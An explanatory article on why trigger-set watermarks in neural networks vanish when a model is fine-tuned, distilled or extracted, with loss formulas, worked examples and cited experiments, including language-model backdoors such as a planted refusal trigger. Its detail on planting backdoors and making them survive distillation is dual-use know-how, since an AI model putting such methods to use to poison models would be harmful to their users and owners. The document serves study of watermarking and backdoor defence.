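# Why trigger-set watermarks are lost when a model is fine-tuned, distilled or extracted

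## How a secret set of inputs is meant to identify a stolen model

A trigger-set watermark is a way for the owner of a machine-learning model to recognise copies of it. During training, the owner teaches the model to give chosen answers, usually wrong ones, to a small secret collection of inputs. These inputs and answers make up the trigger set, which *T2S* (2026), a proposal for watermarks that withstand copying, describes as input-output pairs "known exclusively to the model owner". If a rival service later looks suspiciously similar, the owner sends it the same inputs and counts how many of the chosen answers come back. A model built independently should return them only by chance.

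An owner can check a suspect model for a trigger-set watermark with only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see the answers, which any customer has. Some other watermarks are stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the owner can read them only by inspecting those weights. A company that runs a stolen model behind a web interface is unlikely to hand over the weights.

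The owner can verify the mark on the original model and on an exact copy. The mark sometimes fades when a copier trains the stolen model further, and it often disappears when the copier trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. These losses are well documented, though mostly in experiments on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Some researchers attribute the loss to the copier's queries, which never include the secret inputs. Others suggest that the network may store the mark apart from its ordinary task, or that the triggers may be isolated exceptions that the new model does not learn.

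### Embedding the mark

Two papers introduced the method in 2018, *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* by Adi, Baum and colleagues, and *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* by Zhang, Gu and colleagues. Security researchers already knew that someone who controls a network's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the network misclassify particular inputs and behave normally on everything else. The network has room for such exceptions because it has far more weights than its task requires. Adi and colleagues adapted this attack so that a model's owner can plant a backdoor and use it as a signature.

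In their main experiment Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and drew a class for each at random, so that one swirl of colour became an "automobile". They then trained on the ordinary data and the triggers together. Training proceeds in batches, small groups of examples from which the computer works out each adjustment of the weights, and they added two trigger images to every batch. (They also tried four and eight; two worked best.) Write $f_k(x)$ for the probability that the model $f$ gives to class $k$ on input $x$. Joint training then looks for weights that make this sum small:

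$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log f_y(x)\;+\;\sum_{(x,t)\in T} -\log f_t(x)$$

Here $D$ is the task data with its true labels $y$, and $T$ is the trigger set with the owner's chosen labels $t$. Each term shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the example's label. The two sums have the same form, so training treats a trigger like any other example, and the triggers' influence on training depends on how often they appear in the batches.

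Adi and colleagues embedded the mark both by training a model from scratch and by continuing to train a finished one. Either way, the marked models gave the chosen answer on all 100 triggers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.42 per cent without the mark and 93.81 or 93.65 per cent with it, depending on the method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 74.01 to about 73.6 per cent. The unmarked models gave the chosen answer on 7 per cent of the triggers for CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent for CIFAR-100. These are false-match rates, the share of triggers on which an independently trained model happens to give the owner's chosen answer. If the trigger labels are random, the rate should be close to one divided by the number of classes.

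A high match count is no evidence of copying if the accuser could have picked the triggers afterwards. Anyone can send odd pictures to somebody else's model, write down the answers and present the list as a watermark. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the triggers before releasing the model. The commitment hides the triggers and prevents the owner from changing them later. If the owner reveals the triggers in a dispute, a copier who learns them can train the model to answer them differently, so the simple version of the scheme assumes an honest referee, such as a court. Alternatively, the owner can plant several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, or use a cryptographic protocol that convinces the verifier without disclosing the triggers.

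### Kinds of trigger

Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures belong to no class in the model's task. They are out-of-distribution triggers, inputs unlike anything the model normally receives. Pictures from another task can also serve as triggers. *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a patent that shares four authors with the Zhang paper, gives the example of a food classifier that its owner marks with images of handwriting. In another of its examples, a handwritten "1" is labelled "airplane", and the marked model then recognises both real aircraft and that digit as airplanes.

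Stamped triggers are made from ordinary training images. In the patent's running example, the owner prints the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and relabels them "airplane". The model trains on both stamped and unstamped cars, so it learns to label a car "airplane" when it carries the stamp. The stamp can be much less conspicuous. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, used a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of a handwritten digit. For a spoken-word classifier, they overwrote an eighth of each recording with a sine tone.

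The patent also describes noised triggers, which the owner makes by adding random speckle to a training image and again changing its label. A copier who finds one would have difficulty telling it from an ordinary noisy image. Gu and colleagues point out that the network may memorise the particular speckle, or it may learn to treat all noise of that statistical type as a trigger.

The last common kind of trigger leaves the image unchanged. *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as label flipping, in which the owner replaces the true labels of some training images with wrong ones and trains on the altered data. A photograph of a cat, for example, might be labelled "truck". Such a trigger resembles ordinary inputs, and many similar images train the model to give the correct label instead.

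The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of pictures. If every stamped car is labelled "airplane", the network can learn one rule that also covers stamped cars it has never seen. If a hundred unrelated pictures are labelled at random, no rule connects them and the network has to memorise each picture and its label. Random labels make the ownership test much easier to justify, as the arithmetic below shows, but they leave a copy with no pattern for inferring the labels of triggers it has missed.

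Some owners build triggers from adversarial examples, which are images with small calculated changes that push a model into a mistake. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a large comparison of watermarks and attacks on them, includes a scheme called Frontier Stitching that trains the model to classify such images correctly. A correct answer is then surprising, because the image would fool most other models.

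### Three routes to a copy

A copier who has obtained the weights can run the model unchanged, in which case every trigger still works. More often the copier will fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on other data. Adi and colleagues tested four versions of fine-tuning, in which the copier trains either the last layer or all layers, and either keeps the old last layer as a starting point or first replaces it with random numbers. In every version, most of the fine-tuned copy's weights start from the owner's values, including whatever part of them encodes the triggers. The copy therefore starts with the watermark and loses it only if further training removes it.

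In distillation, a developer trains a separate model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Companies distil their own models, or other people's with permission, often to get a smaller and cheaper model that behaves like a large one. An authorised developer can use the full list of class probabilities, often the raw scores from which the model computes them, and perhaps the original training data with its true labels. Lukas and colleagues describe the classic method, in which the developer rescales the raw scores to spread the probabilities more evenly over the classes. They count it among the methods that need access to the inside of the model.

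Extraction is distillation without permission, using only the model's query interface. The copier sends a collection of inputs, called the query set, to the owner's model and trains a student on the inputs and the model's answers. Papers call the owner's model the source, victim, target or teacher, and the student a surrogate or an extracted model. Extraction takes more resources than fine-tuning but remains practical. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues found that a copier needs about 20,000 unlabelled images for a successful attack when starting from random weights, and about 5,000 when starting from a model already trained on another task. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with a thousand classes, either approach took at least 500,000 images.

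The student in these last two routes receives the owner's answers but none of the owner's weights. *MeMark* (2026) describes a watermark for spiking neural networks, whose units exchange discrete pulses. The owner reads a string of bits from the network's response to a secret challenge. A student trained on the network's ordinary outputs performed the task almost as well as its teacher, with a loss of 2.447 against 2.442. But 44 per cent of the secret bits were wrong when read from the student's outputs and 53 per cent when read from its internal states, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The paper concludes that the mark can expose reuse of the weights but not a newly trained student.

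Adi and colleagues proved that their watermark cannot be removed, but only if a sufficiently persistent backdoor exists and the copier has much less computing time than it takes to train an accurate model from scratch. They acknowledged that a copier with unlimited time and data can always train a model without the watermark. Someone who extracts a model may well spend as much time as training from scratch would take, using the owner's model to label the data for the student. Lukas and colleagues noted that most of the schemes they surveyed, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, were presented without specifying whether the claimed robustness covered extraction.

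### What the student learns from

The owner's interface may return soft labels, the full list of class probabilities, or hard labels, the top class alone. With soft labels the usual training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities lies from another. If $f$ is the owner's model, $s$ the student and $Q$ the query set, the student's maker minimises

$$L_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\;\sum_{k} f_k(x)\,\log\frac{f_k(x)}{s_k(x)}$$

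With hard labels only the top class $\hat y(x)$ is available, and the loss becomes the ordinary classification loss with the model's answer in place of the truth:

$$L_{\text{hard}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q} -\log s_{\hat y(x)}(x)$$

Suppose the owner's model gives a picture 70 per cent for cat, 20 for dog and 10 for fox, while the student gives 50, 30 and 20. The soft loss is about 0.085, and it falls to zero once the student also gives 70, 20 and 10. The hard loss is 0.69, and it keeps falling until the student puts all its probability on cat. Soft labels therefore pass on how the owner's model spreads its probability across the classes, as well as its top class. If that spread carries any trace of the triggers, only a student trained on soft labels can receive it directly.

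A copier who also has true labels can train on a combined loss, which Pautov and colleagues write as $\gamma L_{\text{soft}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{true}}$. Here $L_{\text{true}}$ is the ordinary loss on correctly labelled data, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. This was the strongest stealing attack in their experiments. For triggers with wrong answers, a possible reason is that the second term rewards the student for giving the correct answer where the owner's model errs. All these losses are summed over data the copier chose, so a trigger contributes its own term only if the copier happens to include it.

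### Counting the matches

The survival rate of a mark is the share of triggers on which a copy or student still gives the owner's chosen answer. The rate needed to identify a stolen model depends on the verification rule. Under Adi and colleagues' formal rule, a suspect model must match on all but a very small fraction of the triggers, so a student that matched on only half would not be identified as stolen. Most later methods instead estimate how likely a model that was not stolen would be to match as often as the suspect does.

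Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, set the test out in full. Let there be $K$ triggers and $C$ classes, and let the owner draw each trigger's label at random, with equal chances for every class. An innocent model then matches on any one trigger with probability $1/C$. This holds even if the model has strong habits on strange inputs. A ten-class model that calls every abstract picture a frog will still match only where the owner happened to draw "frog", on average one time in ten. If the suspect matches on $M$ triggers, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

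$$p=\sum_{j=M}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{K-j}$$

With 50 triggers and 10 classes, an unrelated model matches 5 labels by chance on average. The owner needs 11 matches for $p$ to fall below 0.01 and 14 for it to fall below 0.001. Poursiami and colleagues checked the calculation by running 36,000 tests per dataset on models unrelated to the trigger set. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the 11-match rule gave false positives in 0.925 per cent of tests, close to the 0.935 per cent the formula predicts. The guarantee depends on the labels being random and can fail badly if they are not. For noised images that all share one label, Lukas and colleagues had to set the threshold as high as 49 per cent on CIFAR-10.

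Suppose a student model retains a little of the watermark and gives the chosen answer on 20 per cent of the triggers, twice the rate of an unrelated model. Whether the owner can prove copying depends on the number of triggers.

| | 50 triggers | 200 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Matches expected by luck (10 classes) | 5 | 20 |
| Matches needed for p below 0.01 | 11 | 31 |
| Matches needed for p below 0.001 | 14 | 35 |
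| Matches at a 20 per cent survival rate | 10 | 40 |
| Resulting p | 0.025 | 0.000017 |

With 50 triggers, the student falls one match short of the looser threshold, but with 200 it easily passes the stricter one at the same survival rate. This is because the spread of chance matches grows only with the square root of the number of triggers. An innocent model's count typically differs from its average by about 2 matches with 50 triggers and about 4 with 200, while the student's surplus over chance grows from 5 matches to 20.

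Jia and colleagues calculate that, at 95 per cent confidence, a looser standard than either threshold in the table, an owner needs only about 30 queries when the survival rate exceeds 23 per cent, and just under 100 when it is 18.74 per cent. The number rises steeply as the rate approaches that of an innocent model, and if the two rates are equal, no number of queries is enough. The size of the trigger set is also limited, because, as Adi and colleagues and Pautov and colleagues both warn, too many triggers lower the model's accuracy on its real task. Partial survival can therefore be enough for a proof, provided that the owner planted enough triggers and the student kept measurably more of them than chance would produce.

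Extraction often leaves no such surplus. Poursiami and colleagues mainly study hyperdimensional computing, a lightweight kind of classifier that stores each class as one long vector, but they also tested conventional neural networks for comparison. They planted 50 out-of-distribution triggers with random labels, then either fine-tuned the marked network on fresh labelled data or trained a new network of the same design on the marked network's hard labels. The table gives the average number of matches over three runs for the conventional networks.

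| Task | Owner's model | Fine-tuned copy | Student | Expected by luck | Needed for p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 11 |
| Clothing images | 49.7 | 49.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 11 |
| Spoken letters | 50.0 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Phone motion sensors | 50.0 | 50.0 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 16 |

The student models gave the same answer as the owner's model on 90.8 to 98.5 per cent of ordinary inputs. None passed the ownership test in any run, and a larger trigger set would have helped little because the number of matches on the trigger set was so close to chance.

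## First explanation: the copier's queries never reach the triggers

A student model learns about the owner's model only from the answers the copier collects. If none of the copier's queries is a trigger or resembles one, the student's training data contains no example of the watermark to copy. Jia and colleagues made this argument in 2020, writing that a copier who draws queries from the ordinary task obtains the behaviour that matters for that task but misses the behaviour on watermarked inputs. Such a copier needs no technique for removing watermarks and may not know that the model has one.

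This is the coverage argument, because it depends entirely on which inputs the query set covers. It assumes very little about the internals of the owner's model, and much of it follows from the form of the student's loss.

### What the loss leaves open

The soft-label and hard-label losses are both averages over the query set $Q$. Write $f$ for the owner's model, $s$ for the student and $\ell$ for the penalty on a single query. Both losses then have the form

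$$L(s)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\ell\big(f(x),s(x)\big)$$

Two students that give identical outputs on every input in $Q$ have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. So if $Q$ contains no triggers, a student that returns the owner's chosen label on every trigger can have the same loss as one that returns it on none. The student's outputs on the triggers then depend on things unrelated to the owner's randomly drawn labels, such as its random starting weights and how its architecture extends patterns beyond the data.

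The argument also explains why the survival rate should fall to chance. Let $A$ be the answers that the owner's model gives on $Q$. The copier computes the student from $Q$, $A$ and some random numbers. If $A$ does not depend on the labels the owner drew for the triggers, neither does the student. The student therefore matches any one trigger's label with probability $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, just like a model that was not copied from the owner's.

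That condition never holds perfectly. Planting a trigger shifts weights that also affect ordinary answers, so drawing different trigger labels would change $A$ slightly, and soft labels would reveal more of the change than hard labels. The coverage argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that the traces in ordinary answers are too faint for a student to recover the trigger answers from them.

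### Linear models

For linear classifiers with two classes, Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, worked out exactly what a student learns. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the score into a probability. If $w_*$ holds the weights of the owner's model and $w$ those of the student, the slope of the soft-label loss over $n$ queries is

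$$\nabla L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\sigma(w^{\top}x_i)-\sigma(w_*^{\top}x_i)\big)\,x_i$$

The bracket is a single number, the student's error on query $x_i$. Each training step therefore adds multiples of the query inputs to the student's weights, and the weights cannot move in any direction that the queries do not span. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, state where a student with starting weights $w_0$ ends up:

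$$\hat w = w_0 + P_X\,(w_*-w_0)$$

Here $P_X$ projects a vector onto the span of the queries, keeping only the part that can be written as a weighted sum of them. The student's weights come to match the owner's within this span and keep their initial values outside it.

Suppose inputs have three features and the third is zero in every query. The owner's model has weights $(2,-1,4)$, and the student starts with random weights $(0.1,\,0.2,\,-0.3)$. Training changes the student's weights to $(2,-1,-0.3)$, which give the same probabilities as the owner's model on every ordinary input. The third weight stays at its random starting value, and it alone determines the student's answer on the trigger $(0,0,1)$. The owner's model gives class 1 a probability of 98 per cent on this trigger and the student gives it 43 per cent, so the two models predict different classes.

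A fine-tuned copy of the same model starts at $(2,-1,4)$. If the third feature is also zero in the new data, the copy's third weight stays at 4 however long the copier trains, and the trigger still works. In this simple setting, training on the same ordinary data preserves the watermark in a fine-tuned copy but doesn't pass it to a student.

In the linear case, though, leaving the triggers out of the query set is not enough to lose the mark. Phuong and Lampert proved that the student recovers the owner's weights exactly once there are at least as many queries as features, provided the inputs vary in every direction. The student then gives the owner's answer on every input, including triggers that nobody queried. The mark is lost only if the triggers also depend on something that the queries leave undetermined. The white square that Jia and colleagues stamped in the corner of handwritten digits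 would meet this condition in a linear model. The digits sit in the middle of the frame and the corner pixels stay black, so ordinary digits provide no information about the weights on those pixels.

### A network with two inputs

Ordinary data leave much more of a neural network's behavior undetermined, because the network can follow a straight line over those data and turn in any direction beyond them. Jia and colleagues built a small network to show how this affects a watermark.

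The task has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each a random number between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 if $x_1+x_2>1$ and 0 otherwise. The owner wants a mark at $x_2=-1$, a value that never occurs in the task, where the network should answer 1 whatever $x_1$ is. The network uses the function $R(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Jia and colleagues chose the owner's weights by hand:

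$$y=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1\big)$$

For ordinary inputs, every $R$ returns its argument unchanged, and the score inside the sigmoid simplifies to $x_1+2x_2-(x_2+2)+1=x_1+x_2-1$. This is positive exactly when the correct answer is 1. At the mark, $R(x_2)$ is 0 and $R(x_2+2)$ is 1, so the score is $x_1$. This is also positive, so the network outputs 1, as the owner intended.

Jia and colleagues then trained a student of the same design on ordinary inputs, with the owner's model supplying the labels. With its two identical $R(x_2)$ terms added together, the result was

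$$y=\sigma\big(0.96\,R(x_1)+1.08\,R(x_2)-1\big)$$

For ordinary inputs, the student's score is $0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1$, very close to the owner's. At the mark, the $R(x_2)$ term is zero, which leaves $0.96x_1-1$. This is at most $-0.04$, so the student outputs 0.

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Kind | Owner's score | Owner's answer | Student's score | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.8) | ordinary | 0.30 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |
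| (0.3, 0.4) | ordinary | −0.30 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| (0.5, −1) | marked | 0.50 | 1 | −0.52 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | marked | 1.00 | 1 | −0.04 | 0 |

The mark is lost because the copier's queries cannot distinguish the owner's function from others that differ at the mark. For $x_2$ between −2 and 1, the owner's score equals $x_1+|x_2|-1$. As a function of $x_2$ it is a V with its point at zero, and every query falls on the right arm. A network of this design could equally well compute $x_1+R(x_2)-1$, which is flat for negative $x_2$, or $x_1+x_2-1$, which keeps falling as $x_2$ decreases. All three functions agree on every query, but only the V returns 1 at the mark. More queries between 0 and 1, however many, would not help to choose among them. The student's small errors on ordinary inputs have nothing to do with the loss.

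Jia and colleagues also made the unit that produces the mark, $R(x_2+2)$, take part in the ordinary task, where it cancels half of the contribution from $2R(x_2)$. The student still lost the mark, so sharing a unit between the task and the mark does not guarantee that the mark survives if the copier can reproduce the ordinary answers in another way. The example shows that lack of coverage alone can make a student lose a mark, but not how often this happens in networks with millions of weights.

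### The same data with two starting points

Jia and colleagues found the same behaviour in a full-sized network. They had a marked digit classifier relabel its own training images, leaving out the triggers, which had a white square stamped in the corner. They then trained a student on the thousands of relabelled digits. With the false-match rate subtracted, the triggers' survival rate fell from 99.98 to 0.31 per cent.

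Poursiami and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with extraction is close to a controlled test. Their results for conventional networks are at the end of the previous section. They set aside 20 per cent of each training set for the copier, who used the same inputs in both attacks, with the true labels for fine-tuning and hard labels from the owner's model for extraction. The owner's models were 92 to 99 per cent accurate, so the two sets of labels must have been nearly the same, and the main difference between the attacks was the starting weights.

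The fine-tuned copies still gave the watermark response to nearly all of the triggers. The students' accuracy on the triggers fell to chance, even though they agreed with the owner's models on more than 90 per cent of ordinary inputs. According to the coverage argument, agreement on ordinary inputs has no bearing on the triggers, which were synthetic geometric shapes for the image tasks and random vectors for the others.

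With the hyperdimensional classifiers in the same study, Poursiami and colleagues could measure how far fine-tuning moves a model by the angle each class vector turns. On clothing images, fine-tuning turned one classifier's class vectors by 24 degrees on average, and the classifier still matched 42.3 triggers, down from 47.7. As in the linear example, their explanation is that fine-tuning moves the vectors in directions that ordinary inputs span, and the triggers are nearly perpendicular to those directions. Students of the hyperdimensional classifiers matched triggers at close to the chance rate, as did students of the conventional classifiers.

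These results fit the coverage argument, but they do not rule out other explanations. The triggers were absent from the queries, and they were also isolated, unusual inputs with random labels, which a student might fail to reproduce for reasons other than coverage. A better test would vary what the queries cover.

### A pattern that ordinary photographs contain

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet to compare triggers that are absent from ordinary data with one that occurs there naturally. The paper studies attacks rather than watermarks, so its teacher model has a planted backdoor that makes it assign any picture containing a trigger to one target class.

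Four of the backdoors used artificial triggers that other researchers had designed. One is a small patch in a fixed place, another is a translucent picture laid over the whole image, a third adds a reflection like one from a window, and the fourth warps the image slightly. Lee and colleagues also tested a natural pattern, in one local and one image-wide version, that already occurs in some unaltered photographs. The teacher learned to assign those photographs to the target class. They then distilled each teacher on unaltered photographs. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that each model assigned to the target class, for two pairs of teacher and student.

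| Trigger | 50-layer teacher | 18-layer student | 18-layer teacher | Half-width student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.11 | 0.11 | 99.00 | 0.12 |
| Translucent overlay | 99.89 | 0.10 | 99.64 | 0.12 |
| Reflection | 97.73 | 0.80 | 96.37 | 0.98 |
| Warp | 99.98 | 0.09 | 98.25 | 0.58 |
| Natural pattern, local | 99.95 | 96.23 | 99.93 | 94.83 |
| Natural pattern, image-wide | 100.00 | 96.65 | 100.00 | 98.96 |

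With a thousand classes, a model that had not learned the trigger would choose the target class about 0.1 per cent of the time, and several of the students are at that level. These students trained on a mix of soft labels, which had 70 per cent of the weight in the loss, and true labels, which had the rest. The students did not learn to link the artificial triggers to the target class from any traces of them in the teacher's probabilities for ordinary photographs.

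The natural pattern survived because some of the copier's own queries contained it. It appeared in about 5 per cent of the training photographs in the local version and 3 per cent in the image-wide one. Whenever the copier queried the teacher with such a photograph, the teacher's answer favoured the target class and the student trained on that answer. When Lee and colleagues reduced the weight of the teacher's answers from 70 to 50 per cent, the local pattern's success rate in the smaller student fell from 94.83 to 52.51 per cent. The image-wide pattern's success rate hardly changed, at 94.82 per cent.

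Lee and colleagues also kept the teacher fixed and changed the queries. With everyday photographs from another collection, both versions of the pattern reached 100 per cent in the student. With computer-generated images, they reached 94.76 and 100 per cent, though the students classified only about 15 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. A student can therefore do the task badly and still carry the watermark, the reverse of what Poursiami and colleagues found with triggers that the queries missed.

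In their most striking comparison, Lee and colleagues used photographs from only 50 ImageNet classes. When the target class was among them, the pattern succeeded on 94.68 per cent of images in the local version and 99.96 per cent in the image-wide one. Without the target class, both figures were 0. They attribute the drop to the loss of the queries that had supported the pattern. But a student trained on no pictures of the target class may not learn to predict that class. Lee and colleagues also found that the local pattern is spread fairly evenly over the classes, so dropping one class should have left most of the photographs that contain the pattern. A cleaner test would keep the target class and remove only the photographs with the pattern.

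The main comparison has a similar weakness, because the natural pattern differs from the artificial triggers in more than coverage. Lee and colleagues identified the internal channels that contribute most to the target answer and measured how much those channels contribute on ordinary photographs. For the warp trigger, the top four channels ranked at the 0.6th percentile, while for the local natural pattern they ranked at the 79th percentile in the teacher. The natural pattern therefore shares more of the network with the ordinary task, which could itself help it survive.

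### Varying the number of triggered queries

Experiments on language models come closer to changing coverage alone. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained teachers from three model families to refuse ordinary requests that contained the rare string "tq". They distilled each teacher into a smaller student on 3,000 prompts, varying how many contained the string. To check whether a student had learned this particular trigger, they subtracted its average refusal rate on six other two-letter strings from its refusal rate on "tq". A difference of 1 would mean the student always refuses on "tq" and never on the others.

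With no triggered prompts among the 3,000, the difference was within 0.004 of zero in every family. For the Qwen family, they also tried intermediate numbers of triggered prompts, with the string at the end of the prompt. The difference was 0.008 with 60 triggered prompts and 0.513 with 150, and it changed little more with 300. The teachers were the same throughout, so the change must come from the students' training data.

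In two of the families, the teacher was almost unnecessary. Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts, using the refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest. With the string at the end, the Llama student reached 0.886 without a teacher and 0.910 with one, and the Gemma student reached 0.771 without a teacher and 0.805 with one. This is consistent with the coverage argument, in which the teacher only supplies answers to the queries.

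The smallest student, from the Qwen family, reached only 0.013 without a teacher. It was trained on the same triggered prompts and refusals as its distilled counterpart, so having the trigger in the data was not enough. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers to the other 2,850 prompts were easier for a small student to fit than human writing, which left it more capacity for the few unusual examples.

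Queries that contain only pieces of a trigger can evidently also help it transfer to the student. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled language models with six existing backdoors on a popular set of instructions. The backdoors worked on 10 to 93 per cent of test requests in the teachers and on less than 6 per cent in the students. Words from the triggers occurred in only about 1 per cent of the instructions. They then planted a trigger made of three words and varied the share of queries that contained at least one of them. The full trigger worked more often in the student as that share grew, although the three words rarely occurred together in the queries.

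### Predictions and possible counter-evidence

If the coverage argument is the whole explanation, a student should match the triggers no more often than an innocent model does, however closely it imitates the owner's model on ordinary inputs. Adding more ordinary queries should not change this, but adding the triggers, or inputs that share their distinctive features, should restore the watermark.

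Suppose two marked models give identical answers to the copier's queries but store their triggers differently. A copier who trains on those answers, using the same random numbers each time, must end up with the same student from either model. A new embedding method can therefore improve the watermark's survival only if it changes the model's answers to the copier's queries.

The clearest evidence against the argument would be a student that gives the owner's answers to the triggers well above chance, even though its queries contained nothing like them. Jia and colleagues report that their entangled watermarks survive in this way, and Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, report that student language models trained to match the teacher's full token probabilities partially inherit rare triggers. Either result would mean that ordinary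 answers can transfer more of the watermark than the argument implies.

Watermarks that failed to transfer even when the queries covered the triggers well would also count against this explanation. When Sumit and colleagues placed "tq" at random positions in the prompt, the Qwen student did not learn to single it out even from 300 triggered prompts. Instead, it refused more often on unfamiliar strings in general. The explanation also does not show why a mark would fade when a copier fine-tunes the owner's model on data unrelated to the triggers. In the linear case, such data leave the trigger's weights unchanged, so any loss there must have another cause.

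## Second explanation: the model stores the mark apart from its task

Another explanation attributes the loss to how the owner's model stores the mark rather than to the copier's queries. Training can use the network's spare weights for the triggers, so that the network recognises them by features (internal signals that respond to particular patterns in the input) that play no part in its ordinary answers. A student develops the features it needs to reproduce those answers. Its training does not reward detecting a white square that never affects those answers, so the student does not acquire the mark.

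Jia and colleagues describe a marked model's weights as roughly split into one part that encodes the task and another that memorises the triggers. On this view, the split explains both why adding a mark barely lowers the owner's accuracy and why a copier can lose the mark without losing accuracy. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the independence of the main task and the watermark task the root cause of the mark's loss.

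If the mark is lost only because the copier's queries don't resemble the triggers, the owner needs triggers that do. But if the model stores the mark apart from its task, the owner can keep an unusual trigger and train the model to recognise it using the same features as for ordinary inputs. A student that rebuilds those features might then respond to the trigger without having been trained on it.

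### Which neurons respond to a trigger

Jia and colleagues looked for this separation in a network with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. They watermarked it using digits stamped with a white square as triggers, then recorded how often each neuron was active on ordinary and stamped digits. Different neurons responded to the two kinds of input, and fewer responded to the stamped digits, probably because detecting a square is easier than recognizing a digit. A deeper network, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, also showed distinct activation patterns for the two kinds of input.

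Yang and colleagues found separate active regions when they planted Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures in another image classifier. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier research on backdoors, which found that the gradients of the backdoor and the ordinary task are orthogonal. A gradient is the direction of weight change that raises a loss fastest. If two gradients are orthogonal, a small training step on one task leaves the loss on the other almost unchanged.

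These findings support separate storage, but they do not show that it causes the loss. An activation map records which neurons respond, but a neuron can respond without affecting the answer. If the stamped digits all came from one class, they would probably activate fewer neurons than a mixture of ten classes, even in an unmarked network. In the two-input example, the student lost the mark even though the unit that produced it also took part in the ordinary task.

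### Entangled watermarking, step by step

Jia and colleagues designed their method, Entangled Watermark Embedding, to make a network represent triggers and ordinary images in the same way. The owner first picks a source class, which supplies the images for the triggers, and a target class, which supplies their label. For example, a handwritten 3 with a white square might get the label 5. The source images can also come from a different dataset. An unmarked model should rarely assign the triggers to the target class, because otherwise the owner could accuse an innocent developer.

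The owner next chooses where to put the square, because a badly placed stamp can change what the image shows. For example, a horizontal bar near the top of a 1 makes it look like a 7, so even an unmarked model would classify it as one. The owner calculates how much each part of the image affects the measure of entanglement described below, and puts the stamp where the effect is largest. Jia and colleagues then adjusted the whole image in small steps. Some steps lowered an unmarked model's confidence in the target class, to keep the trigger distinctive. Others raised the entanglement between the triggers and real images of the target class.

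The measure is the soft nearest neighbour loss. For a given layer of the network, let $h_i$ be the list of neuron outputs for example $i$, and let $g_i$ record whether the example is a trigger or a real image of the target class. For $N$ examples, the loss is

$$S=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

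Each exponential measures how close two examples are, from 1 if the layer represents them identically to nearly 0 if they are far apart. The fraction is the share of an example's total closeness that comes from examples in its own group. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance, and training adjusts it.

Suppose a layer has one neuron and $\tau$ is 1. If two triggers produce outputs of 0 and 1 and two target-class images produce 3 and 4, the groups are well separated and $S$ is about 0.02. If the target-class images produce 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the groups interleave and $S$ rises to 1.44. A high value therefore means that the groups overlap, and the owner wants to maximise it. The combined objective is

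$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{class}}-\kappa\sum_{l}S_l$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $S_l$ is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer $l$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the entanglement term. Because of the minus sign, training to lower the total loss pushes $S_l$ up.

Training alternates between several batches of ordinary data and one batch that combines triggers with real images of the target class, all carrying the target label. The value of $\kappa$ is zero for the ordinary batches, so that only classification counts, and above zero for the combined batch. The ratio of ordinary examples to triggers needs care. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, extraction could remove the mark when the ratio was above three. Accuracy on the task dropped significantly when it was below one.

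Jia and colleagues plotted the representations in the last hidden layer before and after training. The triggers formed their own cluster when the model was trained with classification loss alone, but overlapped with the target class when the added term was included. In the deeper network, the activation maps for triggers and ordinary images also grew more alike from layer to layer.

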